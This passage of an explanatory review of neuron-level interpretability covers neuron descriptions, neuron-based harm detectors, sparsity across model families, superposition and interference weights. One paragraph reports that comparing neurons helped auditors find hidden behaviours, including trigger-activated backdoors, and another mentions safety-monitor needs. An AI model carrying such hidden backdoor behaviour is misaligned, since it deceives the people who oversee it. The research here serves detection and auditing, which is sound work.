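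Repairing the damage is a harder test because the predictions have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. This score also depends on the baseline. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be repaired, a score of 73% would mean a repair of about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. The test also covers only strong activations.

The ability to write text that excites the neuron unusually strongly is good evidence that the descriptions capture more than the examples the agents had seen, but other text could also excite the neuron.

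testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that results of this kind depend on the text that researchers use. People want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so this critic asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. They also suggest checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. That baseline would be harder to beat than random text, and closer to what a safety monitor needs.

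### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap focused on what a neuron contributes when it fires rather than on what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics seem unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". The neuron's automated description, which is based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention John.

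Since w is fixed, a neuron can add only positive or negative multiples of the same list of numbers. That list could still combine two concepts. If it were the sum of the directions for "John" and "purple", the neuron would push the model towards "purple" whenever it pushed it towards "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

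*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* also gives evidence against the other two objections. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The explanation of a single fact may therefore be long but still readable.

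Other Anthropic researchers still describe neurons as polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from the view that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, depending on context. This is compatible with the 1% figure, which covers only concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment. For example, the model uses the "John" neuron in two kinds of situation, but the neuron adds the same thing in both.

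The better way to count depends on the purpose. Explaining why the model said "John" requires knowing the neuron's output. Anyone using the neuron to detect questions about password cracking needs to know what makes it fire, because it also fires on questions about the Bible and would cause false alarms.

### Neurons as detectors

In their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and what they added to the model's output. The method needed no labelled examples or trained dictionary. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

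A readable neuron detector tends to perform worse than a trained classifier, as sparse probes built from SAE latents did. But researchers needed labeled examples to choose the latents for those probes, which a neuron detector doesn't require. Its obvious use is therefore to detect a new kind of harm for which nobody has collected examples yet. Once labeled examples exist, the case for relying on the neuron alone is weaker.

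Neurons can also be good inputs to trained detectors. *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns from Frozen MLLM* (2026) compared them with the residual stream in three small models that process images and text. With only coarse event labels for training, detectors that used neurons had AUCs 1.44 to 2.29 percentage points higher than detectors that used the residual stream. On XD-Violence, a video dataset for violence detection, their average precision (which is higher when real cases are ranked first) was 4.45 to 6.71 points higher.

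| Average precision on XD-Violence | Residual stream | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 77.87 | 84.24 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 78.19 | 84.90 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 65.94 | 70.39 |

This is evidence that neurons make useful information easy to extract, but it doesn't show that a readable probe can match a dense one. The detector receives the activations of a whole layer of neurons, usually several times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. A person would still have to work out which neurons mattered and check what each one responds to.

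*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also finds that the latents of learned dictionaries score higher than neurons on standard tests of readability, and that transcoder latents score highest. But it concludes that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise", which means that for those latents, training a dictionary mostly recovers parts the network already had.

Neurons may be more useful for finding unknown problems than for detecting known ones. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the corresponding neuron in the original. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that models had acquired in training, including backdoors, which only a particular trigger sets off. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

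### How many neurons a token needs

The case for neurons as simple parts also depends on how many of them an explanation has to include. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extends the sparsity test of Tigges and colleagues to 23 open models. It measures how many of its strongest neurons each model must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The table gives the results for four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token instead of routing tokens to experts.

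| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every family, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

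This growth increases description length. If a fraction p of neurons is active, recording which ones takes up to H(p) bits per neuron, by the formula for on-off latents. That is about 0.96 bits for each of the smallest Gemma's 37,000 neurons and 0.75 for each of the largest one's 1.3 million. The list for one token grows from about 35,000 bits to about a million, not counting the bits needed to record how strongly each neuron fires or what it means. The largest model looks simpler by sparsity because a smaller fraction of its neurons is active, but its explanation is almost 30 times longer.

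inneratom-ai also point out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, a shared one that processes every token. If we count its neurons, their test kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit. This is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

The router may also make neurons look more specific than they are. If it sent only legal text to one expert, a neuron there that responded to any surname might seem to detect judges. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The team has not yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of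 expert depends much less on the token.

Despite its title, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* does not contradict Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, because a model could use a million neurons at once even if each had a clear job. inneratom-ai plan to test the estimate in a separate study by labeling neurons.

### From readable neurons to a readable network

Even a perfect description of every neuron would leave out how the neurons work together. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which form nearly 900 billion pairs. Most neurons affect one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons.

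Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. One of her reasons is that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile.

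Her other evidence comes from VPD, which found fewer active parts in the layers of neurons than there are neurons. If each neuron took part in many unrelated mechanisms, we might have expected more parts than neurons. This is suggestive, but it comes from one small model, and VPD's count depends on how well it separates mechanisms.

If Linsefors is right, the connections may be harder to read than the neurons. The strength of a connection from one neuron to a later one is the dot product of the list that the earlier neuron writes and the list that the later neuron reads. In the example with three colours in two dimensions, suppose three neurons write red, green and blue, and a later neuron reads green. Its connection to the green neuron is 1, but its connections to the red and blue neurons are each −0.5. Someone reading these weights would conclude that red and blue suppress the later neuron.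 If red and blue never appear with green, this suppression may play no part in what the network does.

Turner and colleagues call connections like these interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They argue that such weights would remain even if researchers had a perfect set of readable parts. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Researchers have to look at how the network behaves on data to tell which connections matter, so they cannot simply read the weights as they would a program.

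Cammarata acknowledges that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

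Explanations built from neurons are shorter when they cover only one behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from neurons were as sparse as those built from SAE latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. A person can read 100 descriptions, but could not practically read one for each of the 286,000 neurons that Gemma needs for an ordinary token. However, the larger figure covers everything that affects the prediction, while the smaller one covers only the choice between two forms of a verb.

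Descriptions of individual neurons are easiest to combine when many neurons follow the same rule. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work on arithmetic, which found neurons that detect when a number falls within a certain range and others that respond to numbers in repeating cycles. For example, to add 36 and 47, one group of neurons could favour every answer between 80 and 89 while another favours every answer that ends in 3, so that only 83 gets support from both. One sentence can then explain how the groups work together, however many neurons each contains. The same paper searches for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours. If most behaviours depend on groups like these, researchers might be able to give a short account of a network by describing its groups. They would then have to learn how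 to divide the neurons into groups, and would again need a standard for choosing between divisions.
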